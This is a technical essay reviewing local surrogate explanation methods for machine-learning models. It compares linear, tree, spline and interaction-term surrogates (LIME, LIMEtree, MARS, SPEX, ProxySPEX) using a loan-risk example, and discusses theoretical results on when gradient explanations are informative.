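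In one example, a classifier gives a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball a 99.28% probability of "tennis ball". A small surrogate tree splits first on whether the ball is visible and, if it is hidden, on whether the dog's face is visible. With the ball hidden and the face visible, the tree gives "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever" almost equal probabilities. But when Sokol and Flach hid only the ball and ran the classifier, it gave "golden retriever" a probability of 97%. The leaf's prediction is an average over many perturbed images, most of which also hide other parts of the dog.

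Their correction for this finds, for each leaf, the mask that removes the fewest parts and still reaches that leaf, then replaces the leaf's value with f's output for that mask. In the loan tree, this changes 0.36 to 0.40, which matches f exactly for an applicant who clears the missed payments and keeps the debt. The R² falls back to 0.96 because the leaf's value is now further off for an applicant whose debt is also typical.

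A tree with one leaf for every mask matches f perfectly on every mask. With ten image patches, that takes 1,024 leaves and 1,024 queries to f. Such a tree is a complete list of f's outputs for those masks, and Sokol and Flach liken it to extreme overfitting. A perfect match is not guaranteed for tabular data, where many different inputs fall into the same bins and therefore share a mask.

On three image datasets and two tabular datasets, LIMEtree fitted better than LIME with trees whose depth was two-thirds of the number of features. Sokol and Flach call this two-thirds of LIME's complexity, but tree depth and the number of weights measure different things. With 12 features, a linear surrogate has 12 weights and an intercept, while a tree of depth 8 can have 256 leaves.

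### Quadratics and hinges

QLIME (2020) replaces the line with a quadratic function. For one feature, that is

g(x) = a + b·x + c·x²

A quadratic surrogate gives the user a slope and a second number for how fast the slope changes. It can follow curvature, and it fits the parabola exactly, even at the bottom, where the best line is flat. On binary masks, the squared terms duplicate the linear ones, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, so they help only if the surrogate takes raw feature values. A surrogate with all squares and pairwise products would need 861 coefficients for the bank's forty features. Shrestha and colleagues warn that quadratic surrogates may be more faithful but less interpretable.

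A spline consists of simple pieces joined at points called knots. MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), a method from 1991, builds its splines from hinge functions. The hinge max(0, x − t) is zero up to the knot t and then rises with a slope of 1, and max(0, t − x) is its mirror image. Suppose the applicant's debt is x = 55% of income, and the surrogate for the risk of default is

g(x) = 0.50 + 0.02·max(0, x − 40) − 0.005·max(0, 40 − x)

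At 55%, only the first hinge is active, and g is 0.50 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.80. Each percentage point of debt that the applicant pays off lowers the risk by 0.02 until debt reaches 40% of income, where both hinges are zero and g is 0.50. Below 40%, the second hinge is active, and each further point lowers the risk by only 0.005.

A line fitted to perturbations spread evenly from 20% to 60% would have a slope of 0.0125, which is wrong on both sides of the kink. It would predict a drop of 0.19 from 55% to 40%, where the spline predicts 0.30, and another drop of 0.19 over the next 15 points, where the spline predicts 0.075.

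MARS searches for the features and knots that reduce the error most, and it can multiply hinges of different features to represent interactions. BMB-LIME (2024) fits MARS surrogates to many resampled sets of perturbations and averages them to make the result more stable. But the knots can differ between splines, so the average may have no single kink for a user to read.

Two functions from the earlier sections show how much the choice of shape matters. One is the parabola, and the other is the band in which f is 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 elsewhere. With x0 = 0 and normal perturbations with a standard deviation of 1, the best R² for each shape is:

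| Surrogate | Parabola | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 0.54 |
| Two hinges with a knot at 0 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Tree with three leaves | 0.65 | 1 |

The surrogates that can bend are similar in size, and each outperforms the linear surrogate, but the quadratic is best on one function and the tree on the other. A user who does not know the shape of f in advance cannot pick the right family without testing.

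### Several lines, or a better-placed one

LEMNA (2018), designed for security software such as malware detectors, fits a mixture of linear models. It treats each perturbation as coming from one of several lines, estimates the lines and the assignments together, and returns the weights of the line that x0 most likely belongs to. This suits a model with separate regimes. For the function that equals x₁ when x₃ is positive and x₂ otherwise, a single line over a wide neighborhood had weights of 0.69 and 0.31, while a mixture could recover x₁ and x₂ as separate lines.

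However, a basic mixture does not contain the rule for switching between its lines. If x₁ and x₂ are equal at x0, both lines match f there, so the output alone cannot show which one applies.

MAPLE fits only one line and changes how much each data point counts. It trains a random forest on f's outputs, weights each data point by how often it lands in the same leaf as x0, and then runs a weighted linear regression. Forests tend to split where the output jumps, so a point on the far side of a jump gets little weight even if it is close to x0. The user still reads linear coefficients, though there may be hundreds of them, as Koriche and colleagues found. On the band, MAPLE should return a nearly flat line at 1, which is correct inside the band but doesn't show where the band ends.

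### Trees with soft splits

An ordinary tree needs many leaves to follow a smooth slope. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos therefore fit a tree and convert it into a small neural network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. A split at t normally outputs −1 or +1. They replace this output with tanh(γ(x − t)), which changes gradually between the two values, and then adjust all the splits and leaf values together to reduce the weighted squared error.

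They set γ to 1. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, as in their derivation, a split in the middle initially ranges only from −0.46 to +0.46 and is almost a straight line. Training can sharpen it, but the surrogate may end up closer to a smooth network than to a tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that users can still follow a path from the first question to a leaf. But with soft splits, every input reaches every leaf to some degree, so a single path only approximates the surrogate.

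The user can instead read the surrogate's slopes at x0, but these are again a linear explanation, and the R² of the whole network does not apply to them. Someone who receives only the slopes does not know how well they fit.

The table gives the average R² for four surrogates of the same type of network. The last column is for GLIME, Tan and colleagues' method, which is linear but samples closer to x0.

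| Dataset | Linear (LIME) | Tree | Soft tree | Linear (GLIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

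The soft tree beat the ordinary tree on all eight datasets, and LIME's linear surrogate beat the ordinary tree on the last two. GLIME beat the ordinary tree on six datasets and the soft tree on two. If the methods were scored on different neighborhoods, these gaps partly reflect that difference. Still, better sampling seems to have provided much of the improvement that a more flexible surrogate would have, except on the iris and California data.

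### How much of the gain comes from bending

HF-LIME, the method of Shrestha and colleagues, changes both LIME's sampling and its surrogate. LIME draws perturbations and then weights them with a Gaussian kernel. HF-LIME picks a random direction from x0 and then a random distance, with probabilities that follow the same kernel. It then fits a MARS spline to f's outputs on this sample. The sampling comes from LEMON (2023), which is a useful comparison because it fits a linear model to the same kind of sample.

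The tests covered the three methods on five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths. For a random forest on the wine data at the default width, the RMSE was 0.376 for LIME, 0.124 for LEMON and 0.065 for HF-LIME. The step from LIME to LEMON, which still uses a linear surrogate, therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the total drop. Across all the tests, LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's improvement comes largely from its sampling, and HF-LIME's further improvement from its spline.

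LIME's results also raise doubts about the baseline. Its RMSE was above 0.5 in 14 of the 90 combinations, and it reached 0.985 for a neural network on the breast cancer data, where LEMON's line had an RMSE of 0.228. Always predicting 0.5 would have done better than LIME in those 14. A flat line can do that, so a least-squares line scored on the kind of sample it was fitted to should not do this badly.

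The likely cause is that LIME was fitted on one distribution and scored on another. At the default width on the 13 wine features, a typical scoring sample lies almost 10 units from x0. If the features have a variance of 1, two typical wines are only about 5 units apart. LIME's line was probably fitted much closer to x0, then scored at distances where it predicts values far outside 0 to 1. HF-LIME's 65% average improvement over LIME is therefore a poor measure of what bending adds, and its 32% improvement over LEMON is a better one.

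That gain varied with the model. At the default width, the spline reduced LEMON's error by 27% to 48% for the five forests. For the neural networks, it reduced the error by 26% on the wine data and by 4% to 9% on three other datasets, but raised it by 26% on the breast cancer data. Shrestha and colleagues do not report how many hinges their splines contained, so part of the improvement may come from a longer explanation.

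Before showing the spline, HF-LIME also shortens it by combining the coefficients of all hinges that belong to the same feature. If combining means adding, this can erase a real effect. For example, the line y = x has a slope of 1, but when it is written as t + max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x), its two hinge coefficients add up to 0. In the debt example the sum is 0.015, which is not the slope on either side of the kink. The slope at x0 and the position of the nearest knot would be more useful to the applicant.

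### When trees fit worse

Flexibility does not guarantee a better fit. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022), in *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME*, compared a logistic regression with a decision tree as the surrogate, using the same perturbations and weights for both. Their score is the share of test cases in which the surrogate and f pick the same class for x0 itself:

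| Dataset | Linear | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.794 | 0.789 |
| Film reviews | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Liver disease, best result | 0.949 | 0.821 |
| Hepatitis, best result | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two surrogates differ by 5 cases out of 1,000 on the income data and by 1 out of 100 on the reviews, so neither gap is evidence of a real difference. Both did poorly on the income data. About three-quarters of the people in that dataset have low incomes, so a surrogate that always answered "low" might have agreed with f about as often. The tree's disadvantage is clearer on the liver data. None of these scores measures the fit around x0, where a tree might have an advantage.

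Ranjbar and Safabakhsh suspect that their trees overfitted the perturbations. On the hepatitis data, the tree's agreement with f fell as they added perturbations, while the linear model's rose. More data normally reduces overfitting, but a tree without a size limit also grows as data is added. If f's outputs were unrelated to the features, a tree with 32 leaves fixed in advance would still have an R² of about 0.16 on the 200 perturbations used to fit it, compared with 0.03 for a linear model with five weights. Choosing the splits to fit those perturbations would raise the tree's R² further. A flexible surrogate therefore needs more queries to f, and its score on the fitting sample is even less trustworthy than a linear model's.

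Overfitting can also make explanations change from run to run. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated their explanations of handwritten digits with new perturbations, the average cosine similarity between runs was 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.82 for the soft tree. They see the lower figure as a sign of expressive power and even a possible advantage. But f and x0 were the same in every run, so the differences came from the sampling and the training. A user who sees only one run cannot tell which parts of the explanation would reappear in a second.

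### Whether people can read them

Ranjbar and Safabakhsh also asked people who knew machine learning to rate explanations and to use them to guess the class of a case. Each linear explanation listed up to ten weights, and each tree had at most five levels. The participants rated the trees as clearer on all five datasets, and usually guessed better with them:

| Dataset | Correct guesses, linear | Correct guesses, tree |
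|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 37% | 62% |
| Liver disease | 72% | 52% |
| Hepatitis | 37% | 72% |
| Income (Adult) | 51% | 85% |
| Film reviews | 50% | 72% |

The task favors trees, because a reader can follow a path to a class but has to multiply and add to use a list of weights. Each dataset contributed only 20 cases. The trees that people found clear may also have been smaller than the ones the method builds without a depth limit. In a separate stability test on the breast cancer data, the trees used an average of 25 of the 30 features.

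A pilot study by Sokol and Flach had a more mixed result. Eight people looked at a picture of three objects and judged how the presence of one affected the classifier's confidence in another. They used either six LIME charts or one LIMEtree covering all six predictions. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, yet all eight rated LIME as easy or very easy and the tree as difficult or very difficult. Sokol and Flach think the participants misread LIME's charts and were overconfident. With eight people, the study can only suggest that how easy people find an explanation may not match how well they understand it. Shrestha and colleagues did not test their splines on people, so it is unclear whether an applicant would understand a kink better than a slope.

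### Choosing a family

Knab and colleagues' survey criticizes many papers for comparing a new variant only with standard LIME and choosing measures that confirm their claims. It also found that about half of the methods had no public code, which makes broader comparisons difficult. HF-LIME's test shows why the choice of baseline matters, because without LEMON in the comparison, we would have credited the spline with the effect of the sampling.

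To test whether a nonlinear surrogate helps, one should fit every surrogate family to the same perturbations in the same neighborhood. One should then compare the fitted surrogates on a second set of perturbations and use a third to compute the score shown to the user. The third set is needed because the surrogate that scores best on the second probably does so partly by luck.

The surrogates should also be equally long. A simple measure of length is how many numbers the user has to read, including intercepts, thresholds and knots. Ten numbers allow a line with nine weights and an intercept, a tree with five leaves and four thresholds, or a spline with three pairs of hinges. Fitting each family at several sizes shows whether a tree beats a line at a length the user can manage, or only when it is much longer. If a method shortens its surrogate before displaying it, the score should be for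 the short version.

Choosing the surrogate family once for each model, based on many inputs, is safer than choosing it separately for each applicant. A single input gives a noisy comparison, and two applicants with different kinds of explanation could not easily compare their cases. A more flexible family is worth using if it fits the model clearly better on most inputs, as the soft tree may do on the California data.

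In the loan example, the tree and the line both have three fitted numbers, and their R² differs by only 0.01. All four masks are known, so the fits have no sampling error. The better choice depends on what the applicant plans to do. If the applicant will pay down debt but cannot remove the missed payments, the tree gives the exact drop of 0.30, while the line gives 0.24.

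## Surrogates with interaction terms

A tree is one way to represent the interaction between debt and missed payments. Another is to keep the linear surrogate and add the product of the two mask entries, which is 1 only if the mask keeps both features:

g = 0.28 + 0.12 × debt + 0.22 × missed payments + 0.18 × debt × missed payments

This matches f on all four masks. The applicant can see that reducing debt to a typical level lowers the risk by 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30 if the missed payments remain, but only by 0.12 without them.

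Interaction terms are difficult to add because there are so many possible products of features. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A surrogate with a constant, 100 single-feature weights and a weight for every pair has 5,051 coefficients, too many for least squares to determine from the lime package's default of 5,000 perturbations. Adding the triples makes 166,751. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules out trying them all.

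Researchers have mostly dealt with this in two ways. Some detect the likely interactions first and fit only those. Others assume that few interactions matter and try to find them without listing every candidate.

### Detecting interactions before fitting them

*Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early detect-then-fit method called Mahé. It samples perturbations near x0, as LIME does, and trains a small neural network to predict f's outputs from them. It then inspects the network's weights. If "not" and "bad" both have strong connections to the same hidden unit, and that unit strongly affects the output, the two words probably interact. Training one network avoids having to test every combination of features separately.

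Mahé next fits an ordinary linear surrogate and freezes its weights. For each detected interaction, it trains another small network to fit the linear surrogate's errors. For two words that can only be present or absent, this network has four possible inputs, so it serves the same purpose as a product term. Mahé keeps adding interactions until the fit on held-out perturbations stops improving noticeably.

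For the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland", the linear surrogate of a sentiment model had an R² of 0.62. Adding an interaction between "not" and "bad" raised this to 0.75, and including "bland" as well raised it to 0.92. The table gives average squared errors for three models:

| Model explained | Linear | One interaction | All detected interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding | 0.0098 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 |
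| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.101 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Objects in photographs | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

These averages cover only the inputs for which Mahé detected an interaction, at least 80% of the inputs for each model. The gain was largest for a translation model, where adding one interaction raised the surrogate's AUC for predicting the French word "cet" from 0.75 to 0.94. French uses "cet" for "this" before a masculine noun that starts with a vowel sound, so the choice depends on "this" and the noun together.

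Tsang and colleagues recommend Mahé for inputs with fewer than 100 features. In their tests on artificial data, the detection step needed at least ten samples per feature with 100 features and more than ten with 1,000. With 10,000 features, it failed at ten samples per feature. They also acknowledge that the detected interactions are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Fitting every term up to a chosen order

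With few enough features, one can skip detection and include every product of up to ℓ features. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, define a family of interaction scores as the weights w that minimize

Σ μ(S) · (f(S) − Σ w_T)²

The outer sum runs over every set S of features that a mask can keep, and μ(S) is the weight of that mask. The inner sum adds up w_T for every group T of at most ℓ features within S. When ℓ = 1, the surrogate is an ordinary linear one. Using SHAP's kernel as μ gives Faith-Shap, which matches f exactly on the full and empty masks, while equal weights give Faith-Banzhaf.

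Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only member of this family that keeps the standard properties of Shapley values, such as adding up to f's total change and giving zero to features that f ignores. Their example is a task for a team drawn from 11 people. Anyone working alone earns nothing. Larger teams earn 1 per member, minus 0.2 for every pair of members, because people sometimes fail to cooperate. A team of five earns 3, but the full team earns 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0, so every person's Shapley value is 0. With pairs included, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the payoff rule for larger teams.

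A higher order improves the fit but lengthens the explanation. For an AND of five features, with all masks equally likely, the best surrogates are:

| Highest order | Terms besides the constant | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 31 | 1 |

Yet a single term, the product of all five mask entries, would reproduce f exactly. Including every term up to some order is wasteful if only a few matter.

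### How SPEX finds a few terms among millions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on that kind of sparsity to explain language models. Its features are the words or sentences of the input, and a mask replaces some of them with a placeholder. For a sentiment classifier, f is the score of the positive class. For a question-answering model, f measures how likely the model is to give its original answer.

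SPEX writes the surrogate as a short Fourier expansion. As in the earlier section on interactions, u is +1 for a kept feature and −1 for a removed one. Each term is a weight times the product of the u's for some group of features. With 100 features and groups of up to five, there are about 79 million possible terms. SPEX chooses its masks so that it doesn't have to search through all these terms.

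It starts with eight random masks and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks to query. A Fourier transform turns the 256 outputs into 256 sums, and every possible term contributes to exactly one. If f has only a few large terms, many of the sums will contain just one of them.

To identify that term, SPEX repeats the 256 queries with a chosen set of features flipped, removing those that were kept and keeping those that were removed. The sum stays about the same size, but its sign changes if the flip affects an odd number of the term's features. For a term made of "never" and "fails", flipping only "never" reverses the sign, but flipping both words does not. After about forty flips, the pattern of signs shows which features belong to the term. The flips follow an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify the term if a few signs are wrong. In the experiments, correct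 identification was guaranteed as long as the number of features in the term plus the number of wrong signs was at most five.

SPEX does this with three different sets of starting masks. Whenever it identifies a term, it subtracts that term from the other sums that contain it. A sum that held two large terms may then hold only one, which SPEX can identify.

An input with 93 to 215 features takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries, and one with about a thousand features takes 43,008. The number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of features, but it is large even for short inputs.

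### SPEX compared with linear surrogates

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets. In HotpotQA, the model has to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the features are sentences. In DROP, it has to count, add or sort facts from a passage, and the features are words. They used small models, DistilBERT for the reviews and a Llama model with three billion parameters for the questions. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 new masks per input, which keep each feature with probability one half. The column for pairs shows results for Faith-Banzhaf with ℓ = 2, which was too slow for longer inputs.

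| Dataset | Features | SPEX | Pairs | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | – | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | – | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | – | 0.53 | −0.31 |
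| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | – | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | – | 0.46 | −0.23 |

SHAP's scores are weak evidence of how well it works, because its kernel emphasizes masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing, while the test masks keep about half. LIME's kernel also differs from the test, since it favors masks close to the full text, but this had little effect on its scores. A linear surrogate fitted to the same kind of masks as the test scored within 0.02 of LIME in every row of the table. The gap between LIME and SPEX is therefore mostly due to interactions.

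That gap is large for short inputs and often small for long ones. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX's lead over LIME is only 0.05, and both explain less than half of the variation. SPEX may be missing interactions there that it could find with more queries, or the model's outputs may depend on too many small terms for any short list to capture.

SPEX used an average of 82 terms for the longest reviews, fewer than the number of words, and 73 for the longest HotpotQA inputs. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. A linear surrogate could give each sentence a high weight, but it could not show that the model's output depends on having all three together.

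### How ProxySPEX reduces the queries

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for a regularity besides sparsity. They ran SPEX on 20 inputs from each of two tasks until its R² exceeded 0.9, then checked whether leaving one feature out of a large term gave another large term. For example, if the term for "never", "fails" and "impress" is large, the terms for each pair of those words might be large too. On average, more than 80% of the terms that leave out one feature were also among the largest.

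Boosted trees are good at finding this kind of structure because they add one split at a time and can extend a single-word effect to a pair and then a triple. ProxySPEX therefore replaces the coded masks with random ones and the decoder with an ensemble of boosted trees. It queries f on the masks, trains the trees to predict the outputs, and converts the trees into a Fourier expansion.

The conversion is exact. At each split, the average of the two branches gives the terms without the splitting feature, and half their difference gives the terms with it. For example, a tree can reproduce the loan example by splitting on missed payments and then on debt. With missed payments, the outputs are 0.80 and 0.50, which have an average of 0.65 and a half-difference of 0.15. Without missed payments, the outputs are 0.40 and 0.28, which give 0.34 and 0.06. Repeating the step at the missed-payments split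 gives a constant of 0.495 and coefficients of 0.155 for missed payments, 0.105 for debt and 0.045 for the interaction, the same expansion as before.

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for the same R². They tested it with between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) queries for n features, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. They used the three datasets above, with 64 to 128 sentences or 256 to 512 words per input, and a set of captioned photographs with 60 to 85 words and image patches. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear surrogate fitted with the Lasso. The Lasso's R² leveled off as the number of queries increased, while ProxySPEX's kept rising. SPEX caught up with the Lasso only at the largest of these budgets.

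The trees fail when features interact in large groups but have no effects individually or in smaller groups. They fitted poorly in a simulation that contained only ten random five-way interactions. In XOR, for example, neither feature has any effect on average, so no first split reduces the error and the trees have no basis for choosing one.

### Work in 2026

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) improves on ProxySPEX with a method called ProxySHAP. Like ProxySPEX, it fits boosted trees, but it calculates interaction scores from them much faster. It can then correct for what the trees missed by estimating the interactions in the differences between f and the trees on the masks already queried. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX.

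The correction becomes noisier as the number of features and the order of the interactions grow, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Replacing the trees with a plain regression with product terms gave competitive and sometimes better results, but was impractical for many features or high orders. Most of their scores measure distance from the true interaction values rather than R² on new masks. Many of the tabular models they explained were themselves boosted trees, which may have favored their method, though it kept its lead on other kinds of model.

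*PolySHAP* (2026) adds product terms to SHAP's regression to improve the fit, then divides them among the features to get ordinary Shapley values. These values are more accurate, but like any Shapley values, they do not show the applicant the interaction.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also supports the assumption that few terms matter. It compared language models' outputs with surrogates that kept only the largest 3% or 5% of all interactions, and found very small errors over every possible mask. But even 5% can be a lot of terms. With ten words, it is 51 of the 1,024 possible terms.

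In other work, linear surrogates do nearly as well. ContextCite's sparse linear surrogates predicted the effect of removing sentences fairly well. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads, components inside a language model, that matter most for arithmetic. A linear method with 300 evaluations did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500, although it searched all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96. ProxySPEX had a tenth of the evaluations its developers used for a similar task, so the result is mainly evidence for linear surrogates when evaluations are scarce.

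Outside language models, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) built predictors using only additive explanations. One of these predictors scored 0.895, compared with an average of 0.917 for four black-box models and 0.500 for a constant. The paper attributes the gap between this predictor and the black-box models to interactions. The predictor built from LIME scored below a linear baseline, which scored 0.883. These scores measure accuracy on real outcomes, not fidelity to the black-box models.

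### Whether random masks are the right neighborhood

The R² values for SPEX and ProxySPEX are measured on masks that remove about half of the input. For a 300-word review, only a few masks in a billion would remove less than a third of the words, so the test sets contain none. The scores therefore give no direct evidence about what happens when one sentence changes. Nobody would write a review with 150 placeholders, either, and the model may behave strangely on it.

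Whether interactions matter closer to x0 depends on their type. Suppose that a model's answer depends on three sentences in one of two ways: either it needs all three, or any one of them is enough. The best linear surrogate then has the following R²:

| Chance of keeping each sentence | All three needed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.007 |

When the model needs all three sentences, a linear surrogate is nearly sufficient close to x0, because masks there rarely remove two of them at once. When any one sentence is enough, the linear surrogate has an R² near zero close to x0, but f also hardly ever changes, because only one mask in 8,000 removes all three. A user who plans to delete one sentence can therefore ignore the interaction, but a user who wants to know what the answer depends on needs it. Masks that remove half of the text would find it much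 sooner, since one in eight of them removes all three sentences.

The removal tests in both papers are closer to what many users want. Each test uses a surrogate to select the features whose removal from the full input should change the output most, then removes them and queries f. SPEX beat the linear methods on long inputs, and ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than the Lasso's. These results are better evidence for interaction terms than R² on random masks, but the tests check only whether the surrogate picks influential features and don't measure how well it predicts the size of their effect.

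### Whether people can use the terms

Kang and colleagues write that reading interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to parse than single-feature weights. Neither group tested its explanations on people. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to keep its full R², far more than the four or five interacting variables that people can supposedly reason about at once. A user who sees only the top three terms sees a much less faithful surrogate, to which the published R² does not apply.

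Fourier terms are also awkward to read. A three-way term with a positive weight raises the output when the mask removes none or two of the three words, and lowers it when the mask removes one or three. Converting the term into products of mask entries is easy but turns it into eight terms. If its weight is c, the result is one triple with a weight of 8c, three pairs with −4c each, three single words with 2c each, and a constant. Any error in c is eight times as large in the triple's weight.

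The best human evidence is for much simpler explanations. Tsang and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers two explanations of a sentiment prediction, one from LIME and one with a single interaction from Mahé. For 26 of 40 sentences, a majority of workers preferred Mahé's explanation. The reported p-value is 0.029, but an exact two-sided test gives 0.08. The sentences had 5 to 12 words, the model had classified all of them correctly, and the researchers chose cases where the interaction had the opposite sign to LIME's weights. The workers only stated a preference, so the study does not show that Mahé's explanations helped them understand the model better.

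A few interactions can still be useful for forming hypotheses. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found that a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards that answer. They suggest that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle, which one could test by rewording the question.

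Querying f is a simpler and more accurate way to find the effect of one particular change than consulting any surrogate. A surrogate with many terms is more useful for searching through too many changes to try individually. In ProxySPEX's removal test, for example, an optimizer uses all the terms to choose which features to remove, and nobody has to read them.

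## What a surrogate tells us about the model

A surrogate may match f perfectly near the applicant's current application, but the applicant usually wants to know about a different input, such as next year's application. The conclusions the applicant can draw about that input depend partly on the surrogate and partly on what they already know about f.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this precise by asking which models an explanation rules out. They start with a class F of functions that f might be, which represents the applicant's background knowledge. F might contain all differentiable functions, for example, or all decision trees with at most three levels. They then define two smaller sets:

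F_predict = all h in F with h(x0) = f(x0)

F_explain = all h in F_predict that have the same explanation at x0 as f

Once the bank announces the 0.80, f could be any function in F_predict. Once it gives the explanation, f must be in F_explain.

Almost every explanation rules out some function, so Günther and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling one informative. When n inputs are drawn from the data, there must be a positive probability that some function in F_predict gives a list of outputs for them that no function in F_explain can give. Otherwise the explanation is uninformative, and any list of outputs that was possible for those inputs before the explanation is still possible after it.

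The statement "f returns 0.80 for you" is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it only repeats the prediction. If the applicant knows that f is linear, the gradient is highly informative, because together with the prediction it determines f everywhere. If f is a three-level tree, the gradient rules out too little to be informative, because it is zero almost everywhere and excludes only trees that split exactly at x0.

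### The slope at a single point

The main theorem about gradients is that they are uninformative if all the applicant knows is that f is differentiable. If we plot f against debt and erase all but a tiny piece of the curve around the applicant, that piece still has the right value and slope, but we can extend it smoothly from both ends through any outputs for the other applicants. The proof does the same in many dimensions by keeping f inside a small ball around x0, using any other function from F_predict outside a slightly larger ball, and joining the two smoothly. There are only finitely many other inputs to match, so the balls can be small enough to exclude them all.

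Limiting how steep f can be does not help. Take any function and add the wiggle

(1/k) · sin(k·c·(x − x0))

The wiggle is zero at x0 and has a slope of c there for any k. With k = 1,000, it never changes the output by more than 0.001. The slope at a point can therefore change a lot while the function hardly changes. For the same reason, gradients are uninformative about functions that stay close to a straight line.

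Even if a thousand applicants pooled the gradients from their explanations, they could not rule out any output for the next applicant, because each gradient restricts f only in an arbitrarily small region.

### What a limit on curvature adds

Gradients become informative if the applicant knows a limit on the slope and a limit β on how fast the slope changes. The Taylor bound then holds for every function in F_explain, so the tangent is wrong by at most (β/2)·r² at a distance r from x0.

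Suppose the gradient shows that each percentage point of debt, measured as a share of income, adds 0.01 to the risk. The applicant also knows that the slope never exceeds 0.02 in magnitude and changes by at most 0.001 per point. If debt falls by 10 points, the tangent predicts that the risk will fall from 0.80 to 0.70. The error is at most 0.0005 × 10² = 0.05, so the new risk must lie between 0.65 and 0.75. If the applicant knew only the limit on the slope, the new risk could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.

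The applicant may still be unable to use this guarantee. Say the bank approves anyone with a risk below 0.70. After a cut of t points, the highest risk that the bound allows is

0.80 − 0.01·t + 0.0005·t²

The lowest value is 0.75, at t = 10. No cut in debt is certain to bring approval, although the tangent suggests that any cut of more than 10 points would. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be informative without being useful, since their definition requires only that it rule something out.

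An applicant who does not know β could get a similar guarantee from the bank. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. The bank could derive such a limit from its model's internals, but an outsider who can only query f could not.

### Fits over a neighborhood

The theorem is about the exact gradient at x0, so it does not cover LIME. Günther and colleagues describe LIME as a variant of the gradient, and write that many of their negative results carry over to explanations that can be derived from the raw gradient. LIME's weights cannot be derived from the gradient at x0, because they depend on f's outputs across a neighborhood. Changing f in a tiny ball around x0 can change the gradient completely but hardly affects a least-squares fit.

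In some cases a fit over a neighborhood is informative when the gradient is not. Suppose the applicant knows that f stays within 0.01 of some straight line. The gradient could still differ greatly from that line's slope, because f can have small, steep wiggles. Ignoring sampling noise, a least-squares line fitted to normal perturbations with a standard deviation of 10 points of debt has a slope within 0.0008 of the straight line's slope, and it predicts the effect of a 20-point cut to within 0.036.

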